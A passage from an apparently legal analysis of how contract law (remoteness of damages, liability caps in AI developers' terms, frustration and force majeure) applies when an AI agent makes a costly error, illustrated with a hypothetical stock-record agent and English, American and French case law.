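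The leading recent decision is the Privy Council's *Attorney General of the Virgin Islands v Global Water Associates Ltd* (2020). The government had signed two contracts with one company on the same day, one to build a water treatment plant and one to run it for 12 years. It never provided a prepared site, so the company built nothing and lost the profits of running the plant. The arbitrators thought those profits too remote because they came from the second contract, not the building contract. The local High Court disagreed, and the Court of Appeal there sided with the arbitrators. The Privy Council allowed the claim because the government obviously knew the company couldn't run the plant unless it was built, and it had not limited its liability in the building contract.

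American courts can be less generous on similar facts. In *Kenford v County of Erie* (1986), a county broke its promise to build a domed stadium, and New York's highest court refused to award 20 years of lost profits to the company that was to manage it. The court found the profits too speculative and saw no sign that the parties had contemplated the county paying for their loss.

An English developer might make a similar argument from *Transfield Shipping Inc v Mercator Shipping Inc (The Achilleas)* (2008). Charterers returned a ship nine days late, and because the market had collapsed, its owners had to accept a lower rate for the whole next charter. The owners claimed about $1.36 million. The House of Lords awarded them only the difference between the market rate and the charter rate for the nine days, about $158,000, because the shipping industry generally understood that late charterers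 owed no more than that. Some of the judges reasoned that a party is liable only for losses it has assumed responsibility for.

Patel and Hoffmann think *Global Water* confines that reasoning to losses caused by volatile markets. They are probably right, but the Privy Council only set the question aside as irrelevant to the case, and it mentioned market understanding as well as volatility. A developer that forgot to limit its liability could still argue that everyone in the AI industry knows suppliers don't pay for customers' lost deals. The retailer would reply that suppliers who want this protection write it into their contracts.

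Only what the developer knew at signing counts, because that is when the parties set the price and the terms. Suppose the retailer had told the developer different things at different times:

| What the retailer told the developer | Likely damages, with no limits in the contract |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the deal | $30,000 |
| Before signing, that its trade customers rely on its stock records | $30,000, plus perhaps the profit on an ordinary trade order |
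| Before signing, about the hotel deal, its rough value and the delivery date | $930,000 |
| The same details, a month after signing | $30,000 |

In the third case the developer could have charged more, insisted on human approval for changes to the heater records, or declined the sale. Economists usually defend *Hadley* because it gives customers with unusual amounts at stake a reason to tell the supplier. The stock agent's errors cost its customers about $400,000 in total in a normal year, and this one lost deal would more than triple that. If the developer had to cover such losses without being told about the stakes, it would have to raise the price for every customer.

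The date of the contract is less obvious for a subscription. If a renewal makes a new contract, as it often will, details that the retailer disclosed during the first year should count in the second. Who received the information also matters. A retailer that described the deal to a sales manager has a good case, but one that only uploaded the hotel contract to the agent would struggle, because few courts would treat a developer as knowing whatever its customers store in its software.

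### What the standard terms leave

The rules on remoteness apply only where the contract doesn't provide otherwise, and AI developers' contracts nearly always do. Clyde & Co report the UKJT's view that the ordinary rules on breach, remoteness and contractual limits apply to AI.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for business customers contain no promise that outputs are accurate, and make the customer responsible for deciding where human review is needed. They exclude indirect and consequential damages, including lost profits and data, "even if such damages were foreseeable", and cap any remaining liability at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The business agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 sets the same 12-month cap and excludes indirect losses even if a party "knew or should have known that such damages were possible". ConductAtlas' *OpenAI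 Business Terms*, which tracks changes to that agreement, records the same exclusion in the version dated 1 January 2026.

Under terms like these, the retailer would gain nothing by telling the developer about the hotel deal. If it pays $2,000 a month, it can recover at most $24,000, even for losses the developer expected. The cap may be even lower for new features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services (early trial versions) to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

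The exclusion could reduce the $24,000 further. English courts have traditionally read "indirect or consequential loss" as covering only the second limb of *Hadley*. In *Markerstudy v Endsleigh* (2010), the High Court applied the same limit to a list of losses that followed the word "including", so profits lost as a direct result of the breach were still recoverable. On that reading, the retailer can still claim for ordinary lost sales, subject only to the cap. If the exclusion covers all lost profits, the retailer can claim only the $12,000 for restoring records, and if that also counts as lost data, it gets nothing. Several English judges have doubted the traditional reading since 2016. Anthropic's terms put UK customers under Irish law and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin, so an English court might never decide the point.

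The one OpenAI promise that could matter is its warranty that its services will conform in all material respects with their documentation. If the contract's definition of documentation included the system card, an agent that failed at the rate published there would arguably meet the warranty, and a customer could claim a breach only if it failed much more often.

OpenAI also lifts both the exclusion and the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that the current terms keep these exceptions to the cap. What the developer knew about the failure therefore matters again. A customer could argue that the developer was grossly negligent to release an agent with a flaw it had measured but couldn't easily fix. The developer would answer that it measured the flaw and told customers about it, which a grossly careless company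 wouldn't do. This answer would probably succeed for a flaw that appears in only one session in 10,000.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability to outsiders. These cover claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, such as copyright, but not the ordinary harm an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, instead make customers "responsible for actions" their agents take and require customers to supervise the agents in proportion to the possible consequences.

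### Bargaining for more

Large customers can negotiate their contracts. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, published by the law firm Morgan Lewis in April 2026, reports that more deals include accuracy thresholds and a duty to correct poor outputs, mostly where AI performs critical work. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, which the firm published in September, covers suppliers that use AI to produce work for a customer. The firm would hold the supplier responsible for delivering what the contract specified, and the customer responsible for its own data, its changes and any agreed review that it skipped.

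This division is sensible but seems to be uncommon. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) examined more than 670 technology service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that few contained AI-specific terms. The agreements were publicly filed, so private deals with AI developers may differ. Morgan Lewis's lawyers describe the deals they see, which probably involve unusually determined customers.

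An accuracy threshold is also of limited use to a single customer, who may see too few errors to prove a breach. If the developer promises no more than one wrong record per 10,000 sessions, and a retailer running 200 sessions a day sees two errors in the first 50 days, that is weak evidence of a breach. An agent that exactly met the promise would make two or more errors in 26% of such periods. The retailer would need four errors to make chance an unlikely explanation, since the same agent would make four or more in only about 2% of periods. A promise about a safeguard is easier to enforce. If the developer agreed that the agent would always ask before changing a record, one unapproved change would be a breach. The parties could instead agree a fixed payment for each wrong record, which would avoid arguments about fault and remoteness.

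### The builder in the middle

An application builder that buys a model on standard terms and sells a finished product on negotiated ones can be left with most of the loss when the model fails. Suppose a builder sells the stock agent to the retailer, accepts liability up to $1 million, and learns the details of the hotel deal before signing. It pays the model's developer $60,000 a year. When the agent fails, the builder owes the retailer $930,000. It can pass at most $60,000 on to the developer, so it bears at least $870,000 for an error in a model it did not build and can't repair.

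Without the cap, the developer would owe the $30,000, because it knows that builders sell to other businesses and should contemplate that they will have to compensate customers for ordinary losses. But what the retailer told the builder doesn't count as the developer's knowledge unless the builder passed it on, so the developer could treat the hotel deal as too remote, even though the builder could not.

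An indemnity can leave the business worse off. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers must cover third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the liability cap does not apply to indemnities. If the injured warehouse worker sued OpenAI over an agent built on its model, OpenAI could ask the builder to pay the full cost, while the builder's own claim against OpenAI would still be capped. Anthropic's customers give a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about their data and their use of the service in breach of its rules.

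A careful builder would match the limits in its two contracts and insure any remaining difference. Insurance may be hard to find at a good price because, as Clyde & Co point out, a defect in a widely used model can affect thousands of businesses at once. An insurer that covers many builders could face all their claims together.

### Statutory limits on exclusion clauses

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. If the contract is on the supplier's written standard terms, any clause limiting its liability for other losses must be reasonable, and the supplier has to prove that it is. The court considers what the parties knew or should have contemplated when they made the contract. If the clause sets a cap, the court also considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured against the liability.

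Two software cases show how courts treat clauses that limit a supplier's liability. In *St Albans City Council v ICL* (1996), faulty software overcounted a council's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost revenue. The courts refused to enforce ICL's £100,000 liability cap because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance and the council had little real choice of supplier. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a clause that excluded indirect losses and limited other claims to the contract price, because both sides were experienced businesses that had negotiated the contract.

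A small retailer that clicked through an AI developer's standard terms looks more like the council, particularly if every rival developer offers the same cap. But the capped service may cost very little, and the developer can argue that because it disclosed the failure rate, the retailer could have bought insurance or kept the agent away from important records.

However, the Act generally doesn't protect a UK customer whose contract is under foreign law, unless the supplier chose that law mainly to evade the Act. Anthropic supplies British customers through an Irish company that also serves the rest of Europe, so that motive would be hard to prove. Irish law lets businesses use an express term to exclude the implied promise of care in a service contract.

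American courts usually enforce contract terms between businesses that exclude or cap liability, unless the terms are unconscionable (extremely unfair). California law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, and the state's highest court held in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury, though businesses can still limit what they pay for an ordinary breach. To avoid a cap on this ground, the retailer would have to prove that the developer meant to harm it or knew that it would, and a published error rate of one in 10,000 is far from enough to prove either.

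## Can a known AI failure bring a contract to an end?

A supplier that cannot keep its promise sometimes argues that frustration has already ended the contract. If a court agrees, the supplier owes no damages for stopping and the customer owes no further payments. English courts consider frustration only where the contract doesn't deal with the event the supplier relies on, and they rarely find it.

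Suppose the retailer in the stock-record example pays $24,000 in advance for a year's use of the agent, and an event frustrates the contract after three months. The Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 lets the retailer reclaim its money, but the court can allow the developer a fair sum for the three months of use and for the developer's expenses. The retailer might get back about $18,000. It would recover nothing for lost sales, so in most disputes the developer, not the retailer, would argue for frustration.

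### The music hall and the council houses

English law once made almost no allowance for events that occurred after a contract was made. In *Paradine v Jane* (1647), a tenant had to pay rent even though an army had driven him off the land, because he could have bargained for an exception and hadn't.

*Taylor v Caldwell* (1863) softened the rule. Caldwell had agreed to let Taylor use a London music hall for four days of concerts, at £100 a day. The hall burned down less than a week before the first concert. Nobody was at fault, and Taylor sued for the money he had spent on preparations. Mr Justice Blackburn found an implied condition that the hall would still exist for the concerts, so the fire excused both sides.

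The idea of an implied condition was strained, since people who never thought about a fire can't have agreed what to do about one. The test courts use today comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban DC* (1956). Builders had agreed to build 78 houses for a council in eight months for £92,425. Labour shortages stretched the work to 22 months. The builders argued that the delay had ended the contract, which would have let them charge for the value of their work instead of the agreed price.

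The builders lost. Lord Radcliffe said frustration requires a change that would make performance "radically different" from what the contract undertook, so that a party could fairly say "It was not this that I promised to do." The builders had built the houses they promised, though more slowly and at greater cost than expected.

Even a huge loss of value may not be enough to end a contract. In *Amalgamated Investment v John Walker* (1976), reported in Estates Gazette, a developer agreed to buy a London building for £1.7 million to redevelop it. Within days the government listed the building as historic, which cut its value to perhaps £200,000. The Court of Appeal held the buyer to the price because anyone who buys an old building takes the risk of listing.

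Frustration also covers only events that happen after the contract is made. A problem that already exists when the parties sign falls under common mistake, which requires both of them to have believed something untrue. This makes it hard to treat a model's flaw as a frustrating event. The stock agent could already overwrite the wrong record when the retailer signed, and the developer knew it.

### When the parties saw it coming

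Lawyers disagreed for decades about whether a foreseeable event can frustrate a contract. On the strict view it can't, because a party that sees a risk and signs without a protective clause has accepted it, and the price presumably reflects that.

Lord Denning rejected the strict view in *Ocean Tramp Tankers v V/O Sovfracht* (1964), known as *The Eugenia*. In September 1956 charterers hired a ship for a voyage to India by way of the Black Sea. Both sides realised that the Suez Canal might close, but they could not agree on a clause about it. The charterers then let the ship enter the canal, in breach of a clause about war zones, and the closure trapped it there.

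In The Eugenia (1964), Lord Denning said that a foreseen event can still frustrate a contract if the contract makes no provision for it. This was a dictum, as it did not decide the case. The charterers lost because their own breach had trapped the ship in the Suez Canal. The canal's closure alone would not have helped them either, because the voyage round Africa would have taken 138 days instead of 108, which was not radically different. Still, the facts support his view of foreseeability. When two parties argue over a risk and give up without agreeing, they leave it open, and it is artificial to say that one of them accepted it.

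The Court of Appeal largely settled the argument in *Edwinton Commercial Corp v Tsavliris Russ (Worldwide Salvage & Towage) Ltd* (2007), known as *The Sea Angel*. A salvage company had hired a small tanker for up to 20 days, at $13,000 a day, to take oil off a wreck near Karachi. The tanker did its work, but the port authority refused to let it leave without security for the cost of the pollution. It stayed for 108 more days, and hire for that period came to about $1.4 million at the agreed rate, on a charter worth $260,000. The salvage company argued that the delay had frustrated the charter.

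Lord Justice Rix found the arguments about foreseeability "over-refined", because "most events are to a greater or lesser degree foreseeable". He preferred to weigh together the contract's terms and context, what both sides knew and expected, the nature of the event, the prospects of performing later, and the justice of the result. The less foreseeable an event's type and impact, the more the event supports the case for frustration.

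The salvage company lost. The industry's standard terms dealt with authorities that refuse to release equipment, so the general risk was plain even if nobody had met this form of it before. The charter also put the risk of delay on the company, and the company had not yet tried the Pakistani courts when it declared the charter over. But Lord Justice Rix warned against treating foreseeability as decisive. Strikes have frustrated contracts that expressly mentioned them, because the strikes lasted far longer than the parties had bargained for.

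He also quoted a textbook on how likely an event must be before a court infers that a party accepted the risk. The event must be one that any person of ordinary intelligence would regard as likely, or that the parties could reasonably have foreseen "as a real possibility". The stock agent's failure meets both tests. At 200 long sessions a day and one error per 10,000 sessions, the retailer should expect about seven errors a year, and the chance of a year without any is below one in a thousand. If an error did extraordinary damage, the extent of the damage would be less foreseeable than the type of error.

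In *Canary Wharf (BP4) T1 Limited v European Medicines Agency* (2019), the High Court applied the same approach to Brexit. The agency, an EU body, had committed in 2011 to a 25-year lease in London, and it argued that Brexit would frustrate the lease. Mr Justice Marcus Smith accepted that Brexit was not relevantly foreseeable in 2011. But he held that it would not frustrate the lease, because the parties could foresee that something might force the agency to leave during the 25 years, and the lease let it sublet or assign the premises. The agency began an appeal but dropped it after finding a subtenant.

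His reasoning depends on how broadly a court describes the event, as in negligence. Few people could have predicted why a particular AI model would disappear in 2026, but anyone signing a five-year contract to use one could foresee that it might.

### The sign on the hotel roof

One party may also know of a risk that the other does not, as in *Walton Harvey v Walker and Homfrays* (1931). Walker and Homfrays owned a hotel in Manchester and gave Walton Harvey, an advertising business, the right to display a sign on it for seven years. Before the seven years ended, the local authority used its statutory powers to buy the hotel compulsorily and demolish it. When the parties made the contract, only the owners knew of this risk.

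The owners argued that the hotel's demolition had ended the contract. Their case resembled *Taylor v Caldwell*, because the sign could not be displayed once the building was gone and the owners had not chosen to demolish it. The Court of Appeal nevertheless made them pay damages, because they could have protected themselves with a clause in the contract and had not done so.

A developer that knows about a failure mode when its customer doesn't is in a similar position. It can decide whether to mention the risk and draft the contract accordingly. Publishing a system card may not put the customer on equal terms. The advertisers in *Walton Harvey* could presumably have looked up the legislation that gave the authority its powers, but the court still distinguished between the party that knew and the party that didn't. It would be harder to call a customer ignorant if it had received the card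 with its contract.

The analogy is also weak because an outsider demolished the hotel, while a model that invents a fact or edits the wrong record is the developer's own product working badly. The hotel owners could not perform the rest of their contract, whereas the agent can keep working after its error. A developer sued over a wrong record would therefore argue that it had promised only reasonable care, or rely on its liability cap, well before it claimed frustration.

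*Walton Harvey* fits better where the developer knows something about the model's future. A developer that signs a three-year contract knowing that a regulator is about to ban the model, and says nothing, can hardly claim that the ban excuses it from performing. After *The Sea Angel*, a court would treat this knowledge as one factor among several, but would give it heavy weight.

### Events of a party's own making

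A party can't end a contract by relying on an event that it chose to bring about. Lawyers call this self-induced frustration. The leading case is the Privy Council's *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935). A Canadian company hired a trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*, which needed a licence to fish. The company operated five such vessels, but the minister offered it only three licences and asked which vessels should get them. The company left out the *St. Cuthbert* and then refused to pay for the hire.

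The Privy Council held that the company's own "act and election" had kept the trawler from fishing. The court below had also reasoned that the company knew about the licensing law when it renewed the hire at a 25% reduction without asking for a protective clause. The Privy Council expressed no disagreement but left the point undecided.

*J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmüller B.V.* (1990), known as *The Super Servant Two*, was a harder case for the Court of Appeal. Wijsmüller, a shipping company, had agreed to carry a drilling rig from Japan to the Rotterdam area on either of two barges, whichever it preferred. It intended to use Super Servant Two, which sank in the Zaire River months before the voyage. Wijsmüller had already promised the other barge to different customers, so it told the rig's owners that neither was available.

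The court held that the contract was not frustrated even if the sinking was nobody's fault, because Super Servant One could still have carried the rig and Wijsmuller had decided to use it for other customers. If Wijsmuller's carelessness had sunk the barge, that would also have defeated the frustration argument, whether or not Wijsmuller owed the rig's owners a duty of care at the time.

The result was hard on Wijsmuller, which could not have kept all its promises with one barge. *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, a journal note on the trial ruling, points out that a supplier with a partial shortage is likely to be in breach towards every customer it leaves short, unless its contracts contain a suitable clause. But the rule has a sound purpose, because without it a supplier that lost some of its capacity could keep its most profitable customers and owe the others nothing.

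For an AI developer, almost everything that leads to a failure involves a choice of this kind. The developer decides when to release a model and with which safeguards. If the developer's tests had already found the flaw, it would struggle to call the resulting failure an outside event. The deployer often chooses the configuration, so a retailer that switched off the approval step could not argue that unapproved changes had frustrated its contract.

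Withdrawing a model is usually the clearest example of a developer's own choice. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company regularly retires older models to free capacity for new ones, gives customers at least 60 days' notice, and then lets requests to the old model fail. It announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, exactly 60 days later. A developer that had promised to keep a model available longer could not use its own retirement schedule as an excuse.

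A government order is more likely than a known AI failure to frustrate a contract, but the developer may still have a choice about how to respond. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled two Claude models for all its customers to comply with a US directive about foreign nationals. A court would ask whether the developer could have kept serving the customers whom the order didn't cover.

### Impracticability in American law

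American courts apply a similar test. Under section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party is excused if an event makes its performance impracticable without its fault and both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. The language of the contract or the circumstances can rule out this excuse. A related doctrine, frustration of purpose, covers a party that can still perform but would no longer get anything worthwhile in return.

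In *Lloyd v Murphy* (1944), California's highest court took a fairly strict view of foreseeable events. A tenant had leased premises in Beverly Hills to sell new cars, on a five-year lease that began in September 1941. In January 1942, after the United States entered the war, the government restricted new car sales. The landlord offered to lower the rent and let the tenant use the premises for other business, but the tenant left and argued that the restrictions had ended the lease.

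Justice Roger Traynor disagreed. The country was preparing for war when the parties signed, so they could have foreseen restrictions on car sales, and the lack of a clause covering them suggested that the tenant had accepted the risk. The premises also remained useful. That alone could easily have justified the decision, so the case is weaker authority on foreseeability than it first appears.

*Transatlantic Financing v United States* (1966) takes a more cautious approach. A shipping company had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for about $306,000. The Suez Canal closed during the voyage, so the ship went round Africa, and the company claimed nearly $44,000 for the extra distance. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that "foreseeability or even recognition of a risk does not necessarily prove its allocation". People sometimes leave a known risk out of a contract because they can't agree about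 it or are too busy.

The company lost anyway, because a cost increase of about 14% did not make the voyage impracticable. The judge still treated the known danger of closure as relevant. Because the company had some reason to expect trouble, he was more willing to make it bear an abnormal cost.

His caution is persuasive when the parties only half noticed a risk, but less so when a developer has measured a failure, published the rate and sold the product without fixing it. That developer could not plausibly claim that the absence of errors was a basic assumption of the contract.

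American law is more favourable to a supplier in Wijsmuller's position. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, excuses a seller that loses part of its capacity if it divides what remains fairly among its customers. Access to a model is probably a service, so the rule may apply only by analogy. An American developer that lost a data centre and cut every customer's usage by a third could reasonably argue that it was excused, while an English developer would probably need a contract clause covering the loss.

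### The stock agent and the missing model

After the stock agent overwrites the garden-heater record, it still handles nearly all the retailer's sessions correctly, and both companies can carry on as before. The error also comes from a flaw that existed before they signed. The situation is therefore unlike that of the burned music hall. The same is true of most inaccurate outputs, because a customer that buys a model's work expects some of it to be wrong. If the output is worse than the contract allows, the supplier has performed badly, and the customer's remedy is a claim for breach.

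A serious enough breach lets the customer end the contract and claim damages, but English courts also set a high standard for this. In *Hongkong Fir Shipping v Kawasaki* (1962), a ship spent about 20 weeks of a two-year charter under repair because its owners had supplied it in poor condition. The charterers could not end the contract because the delay had not deprived them of substantially the whole benefit of it. One wrong record in 10,000 sessions would fall far short of that standard, but an agent that corrupted the database every week might meet it.

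A deployer has more reason to think about frustration when its chosen model disappears. Suppose an application builder sells the retailer the stock agent for three years, at $100,000 a year, and runs it on another company's model. The contract has no clause about losing the model. Under English law, the likely results are:

| Event | Does it end the builder's contract with the retailer? |
|---|---|
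| The developer retires the model, and another can do the job | No, the builder must switch |
| The same happens, but the contract names the model | Probably not, because the builder could see the retirement coming |
| The developer cuts the builder's capacity, and the builder serves only its larger customers | No, the builder chose whom to drop |
| A new UK law bans AI agents from editing stock records | Probably yes |

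Switching models may be expensive, since the builder would have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and perhaps pay more for each session. It would still have to pay, even if the total were $40,000. In *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH* (1962), the House of Lords held that a seller of Sudanese groundnuts had to ship them to Hamburg round Africa after the Suez Canal closed, even though the route was more than twice as long, because the buyer would receive the same goods. A retailer that gets accurate stock records from a different model is in much the same position as that buyer.

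If the contract names the model, the builder has a better argument that the contract has ended, because no substitute would be exactly what it promised. It would then have to explain why it promised a model for three years when the developer publishes retirement dates. Its argument is stronger if the model suddenly becomes unavailable years before its published retirement date and nothing else can do the work.

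A change in the law is the most promising ground for ending a contract, since courts don't expect anyone to break the law to keep a promise. But the new law has to ban most of what the contract covers. In *Scanlan's New Neon Limited v Tooheys Limited*, the High Court of Australia held that businesses had to keep paying for hired neon signs despite a wartime government ban on lighting them. A law that only stopped the agent from editing medicine records would probably leave the rest of the retailer's contract in force.

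The ban must also come from a legal system whose bans the court recognises. The agency in the *Canary Wharf* case argued that EU law would take away its power to perform the lease, and the judge held that this would be irrelevant under English law even if it were true. But English courts recognise a ban in the country where the contract requires performance. A developer barred by American law from serving British customers would therefore want to show that the contract required it to perform in the United States, where its servers were. The customer would reply that the contract required a working service in Britain and let the developer choose where to put its servers.

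## When does a force majeure clause excuse an AI failure?

Defenses of frustration and impracticability rarely succeed, so most businesses specify in the contract what excuses nonperformance. A typical force majeure clause lists events such as floods, strikes and government orders, then adds a catch-all for other causes beyond the parties' control. Some clauses suspend a party's duties until the event passes, and others let the parties end the contract.

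The party relying on a force majeure clause has to prove that it applies. The event must be listed in the clause or fall within its catch-all wording, and it must have been beyond the party's control and have caused the failure. The party must also have taken reasonable steps to avoid the event or its effects, which the Court of Appeal treated as a general requirement in *Channel Island Ferries v Sealink* (1988).

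American courts disagree about whether the event must also have been unforeseeable. This matters a great deal to an AI developer, because it may have described the event in its own system card.

### Late jets and cheap oil

Between 1965 and 1968 the aircraft maker Douglas agreed to supply Eastern Air Lines with nearly 100 jets for about half a billion dollars. It delivered 90 of them an average of about 80 days late. The company blamed the Vietnam War, because the government had pressed manufacturers to put military orders first. Its contracts excused delays caused by "any act of government, governmental priorities, allocation regulations or orders". The trial judge told the jury that an event could not excuse the company if the event had been reasonably foreseeable when the parties signed, and Eastern won a judgment of about $24.6 million.

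In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), Judge Ainsworth, writing for a federal appeals court applying California law, reversed that judgment and ordered a new trial. Courts presume that a party accepts foreseeable risks because it could have named them in the contract. A party that did name the risk has already protected itself, so it doesn't have to prove that the event was unforeseen. But Ainsworth read general phrases such as "causes beyond its control" as covering only unforeseen events, unless trade practice or the circumstances showed that the parties meant more.

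Texas judges later split over a catch-all phrase in a force majeure clause. Olmos, a drilling company, had agreed to look for oil and gas on land that ConocoPhillips leased, and to pay $500,000 if it missed the deadline to start. The price of oil then fell sharply, Olmos's financier backed out, and Olmos could not find another. The contract suspended the deadline if fire, flood, war or "any other cause not enumerated herein" beyond Olmos's reasonable control prevented or hindered the work.

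In *TEC Olmos, LLC v. ConocoPhillips Company* (2018), Chief Justice Radack held for the majority that the force majeure clause's catch-all covered only unforeseeable events, and that a fall in the oil price is always foreseeable. She reasoned that without that limit the clause would be meaningless, because a party could rely on any event outside its control, even one both sides had considered while drafting. She also thought a fall in prices was too unlike the events listed in the clause for the catch-all to cover it.

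Justice Brown, dissenting in *TEC Olmos*, objected that the majority had added a term the parties left out. If the parties had wanted only unforeseeable events to count, they could have added that adjective. Brown added that they had chosen "hindered", which sets a low threshold, and that the clause only postponed the drilling.

Brown has the better argument about the wording. The catch-all would still mean something without a foreseeability test, because Olmos would have to prove that the cause was beyond its control and that it had worked diligently to remove that cause. But the majority may have reached the right result, because another term made Olmos bear all the risks and costs of drilling, which arguably include raising the money.

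Both judges discussed *Gulf Oil v Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1983), in which a federal court went further than the Texas majority. Gulf had guaranteed a daily quantity of gas, and its force majeure clause listed pipeline repairs. The court still required Gulf to show that the repairs were unforeseeable and infrequent. Brown attributes the ruling to the guarantee, because a company that promises a fixed amount every day has already accepted the risk of routine maintenance. An AI supplier that guarantees a level of accuracy similarly accepts the risk of routine model errors.

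### A roller rink and a drug factory

New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly. *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), a New York Court of Appeals case, involved a company that ran a roller-skating rink in a rented supermarket. Its lease required $1 million of liability insurance. When its insurer declined to renew the policy, the company could not find enough cover elsewhere because few insurers would take on such risks at the time.

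The lease excused failures caused by labour disputes, loss of utilities, war and "other similar causes". The court held that a clause ordinarily covers an event only if it specifically includes it, and that general words cover only events of the same kind as those listed. The listed events interrupt the daily running of a business, while the insurance protected the landlord, so the company lost its lease.

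If a force majeure clause contains only general words, a New York court has no list of events to compare the event with, so it may instead consider whether the event was foreseeable. New York law is less clear on this point, and Kilpatrick Townsend's *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Force Majeure Defenses* cites a 1989 federal decision that found it unsettled.

Even naming an event may not be enough if the words are vague. In *Watson Laboratories, Inc. v. Rhône-Poulenc Rorer, Inc.* (2001), decided by the US District Court for the Central District of California, a drug company had promised to supply Watson with a blood pressure medicine that only one factory in the world was approved to make. The factory had broken manufacturing rules, and under a settlement the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could halt production if it broke them again. Both companies knew this when they signed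 the contract in June 1997. The FDA halted production in August 1998.

The judge did not think the clause gave the supplier the protection that Ainsworth described, even though it listed "regulatory, governmental, or military action or inaction". He considered the phrase boilerplate and thought that companies aware of a specific regulatory risk should say expressly who bears it. The supplier had also promised to maintain the capacity to make the drug. The judge distinguished *Eastern Air Lines* because its clause referred to precisely the kind of government action that had delayed the jets.

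He also held that every event on the list had to be beyond the supplier's reasonable control, and noted that California law would require this even if the clause didn't. So a supplier can't excuse a failure it could have prevented just by listing it in the clause.

### A dam burst and an offer of euros

English law has no general doctrine of force majeure, so courts start from the words of the clause. They don't normally add a requirement that the event was unforeseeable, so parties more often argue about causation and effort.

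In November 2015 a dam burst at a Brazilian iron ore mine and stopped production. Limbungan had agreed to provide cargoes of ore pellets for a shipowner to carry from Brazil to Malaysia. Its contract excused failures "resulting from" accidents at the mine if they directly affected its performance. But demand at the Malaysian steel mills had already collapsed, and the trial judge found that Limbungan would probably not have supplied the next five cargoes even if the dam had held, so he refused to let it rely on the clause. But he awarded the shipowner only $1 a shipment, because the disaster would have stopped the cargoes even if Limbungan had been ready to supply them.

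In *Classic Maritime v Limbungan* (2019), where Lord Justice Males gave the leading judgment, the Court of Appeal agreed that the clause did not protect Limbungan and increased the damages to about $19.9 million. Quadrant Chambers, a set of barristers, notes that leading textbooks had suggested that a party need not prove it would otherwise have performed. Whether a party must prove this now depends on the clause's wording. Suppose an application builder had promised to deliver a stock agent by the end of June but was three months behind when a government order disabled the underlying model. Under a clause like Limbungan's, the builder would still be liable.

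The leading English case on how much effort a party must make to overcome a force majeure event concerns sanctions. RTI hired MUR, a shipowner, to carry bauxite and agreed to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the US imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, and MUR stopped performing because it expected trouble receiving dollars. RTI offered to pay in euros. According to Lewis, a barrister, the clause covered only events that "cannot be overcome by reasonable endeavors from the Party affected", so RTI argued that MUR should have taken the euros.

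The Supreme Court sided with MUR in 2024. Gatehouse Chambers' *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024) explains that a duty to make reasonable endeavours does not require a party to accept something different from what the contract promised, even if the substitute would not harm it. This rule makes the result easier to predict, because a court only has to compare the offer with the contract.

Under the rule, an AI contract's description of the service matters as much for force majeure as it does for frustration. If the contract names the model, the builder can argue that reasonable endeavours don't require it to supply a different one. A builder that promised only a working stock agent must try to switch models.

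### Foreseeability in France and in international sales

In other legal systems, foreseeability is part of the rule itself. Under article 1218 of the French Civil Code, an event is force majeure if it was beyond the party's control, the party could not reasonably have foreseen it when making the contract, and appropriate measures could not have avoided its effects. A temporary event usually suspends the obligation, and a permanent one ends the contract.

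Article 79 of the UN convention on international sales of goods excuses a party only if it could not reasonably have been expected to take the obstacle into account when it signed the contract. The United States and France have joined the convention, but the United Kingdom has not. The convention would seldom apply to an AI subscription, because the customer isn't buying goods.

Neither rule would help a developer that had published the failure rate before the sale. Trans-Lex's *Principle VI.3*, part of a collection of rules for international trade, addresses existing flaws more directly. An obstacle that existed when the parties signed counts as force majeure only if the affected party did not know about it and a reasonable person in its position could not have known. This excludes a developer that had measured the flaw or would have found it through ordinary testing.

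French companies can agree different terms, and commonly do, so the practical difference between French and English law is the starting point. A French supplier that wants cover for foreseeable events should say so in the contract, while a customer under English law who wants to exclude them should ask for the word "unforeseeable" in the clause.

### Wrong records and outages

A force majeure clause excuses a failure to perform, but under standard terms a wrong output often doesn't count as a failure to perform. Anthropic, for example, doesn't promise accurate outputs, and its customers must tell their own users to check factual statements independently. A supplier with these terms doesn't need force majeure when its model invents a fact.

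Suppose the stock agent's developer promised that the agent would always ask before changing a record, and the agent changes the garden-heater record without asking. The developer might invoke a force majeure clause, arguing that the error was beyond its control because it can't predict what the model will do in a given session. The clause wouldn't apply, even on Brown's generous reading of a catch-all, because the failure was within the developer's reasonable control. It could have put the approval step in ordinary software outside the model, which would block any change until a person agreed to it. A court that followed Radack would have a second reason to refuse to excuse the developer, because the error appeared in the system card.

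The developer could add "errors inherent in AI systems" to the events listed in the force majeure clause. Under *Eastern Air Lines*, the errors would then not have to be unforeseeable, but they would still have to be beyond the developer's control. An English court would also hesitate to read the words as cancelling the main promise, and if the clause is in the developer's standard terms, the developer would have to show that it was reasonable. The developer would do better to promise less, for example, by promising no more than one wrong record in 10,000 sessions.

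Outages are harder to classify because their causes vary so much:

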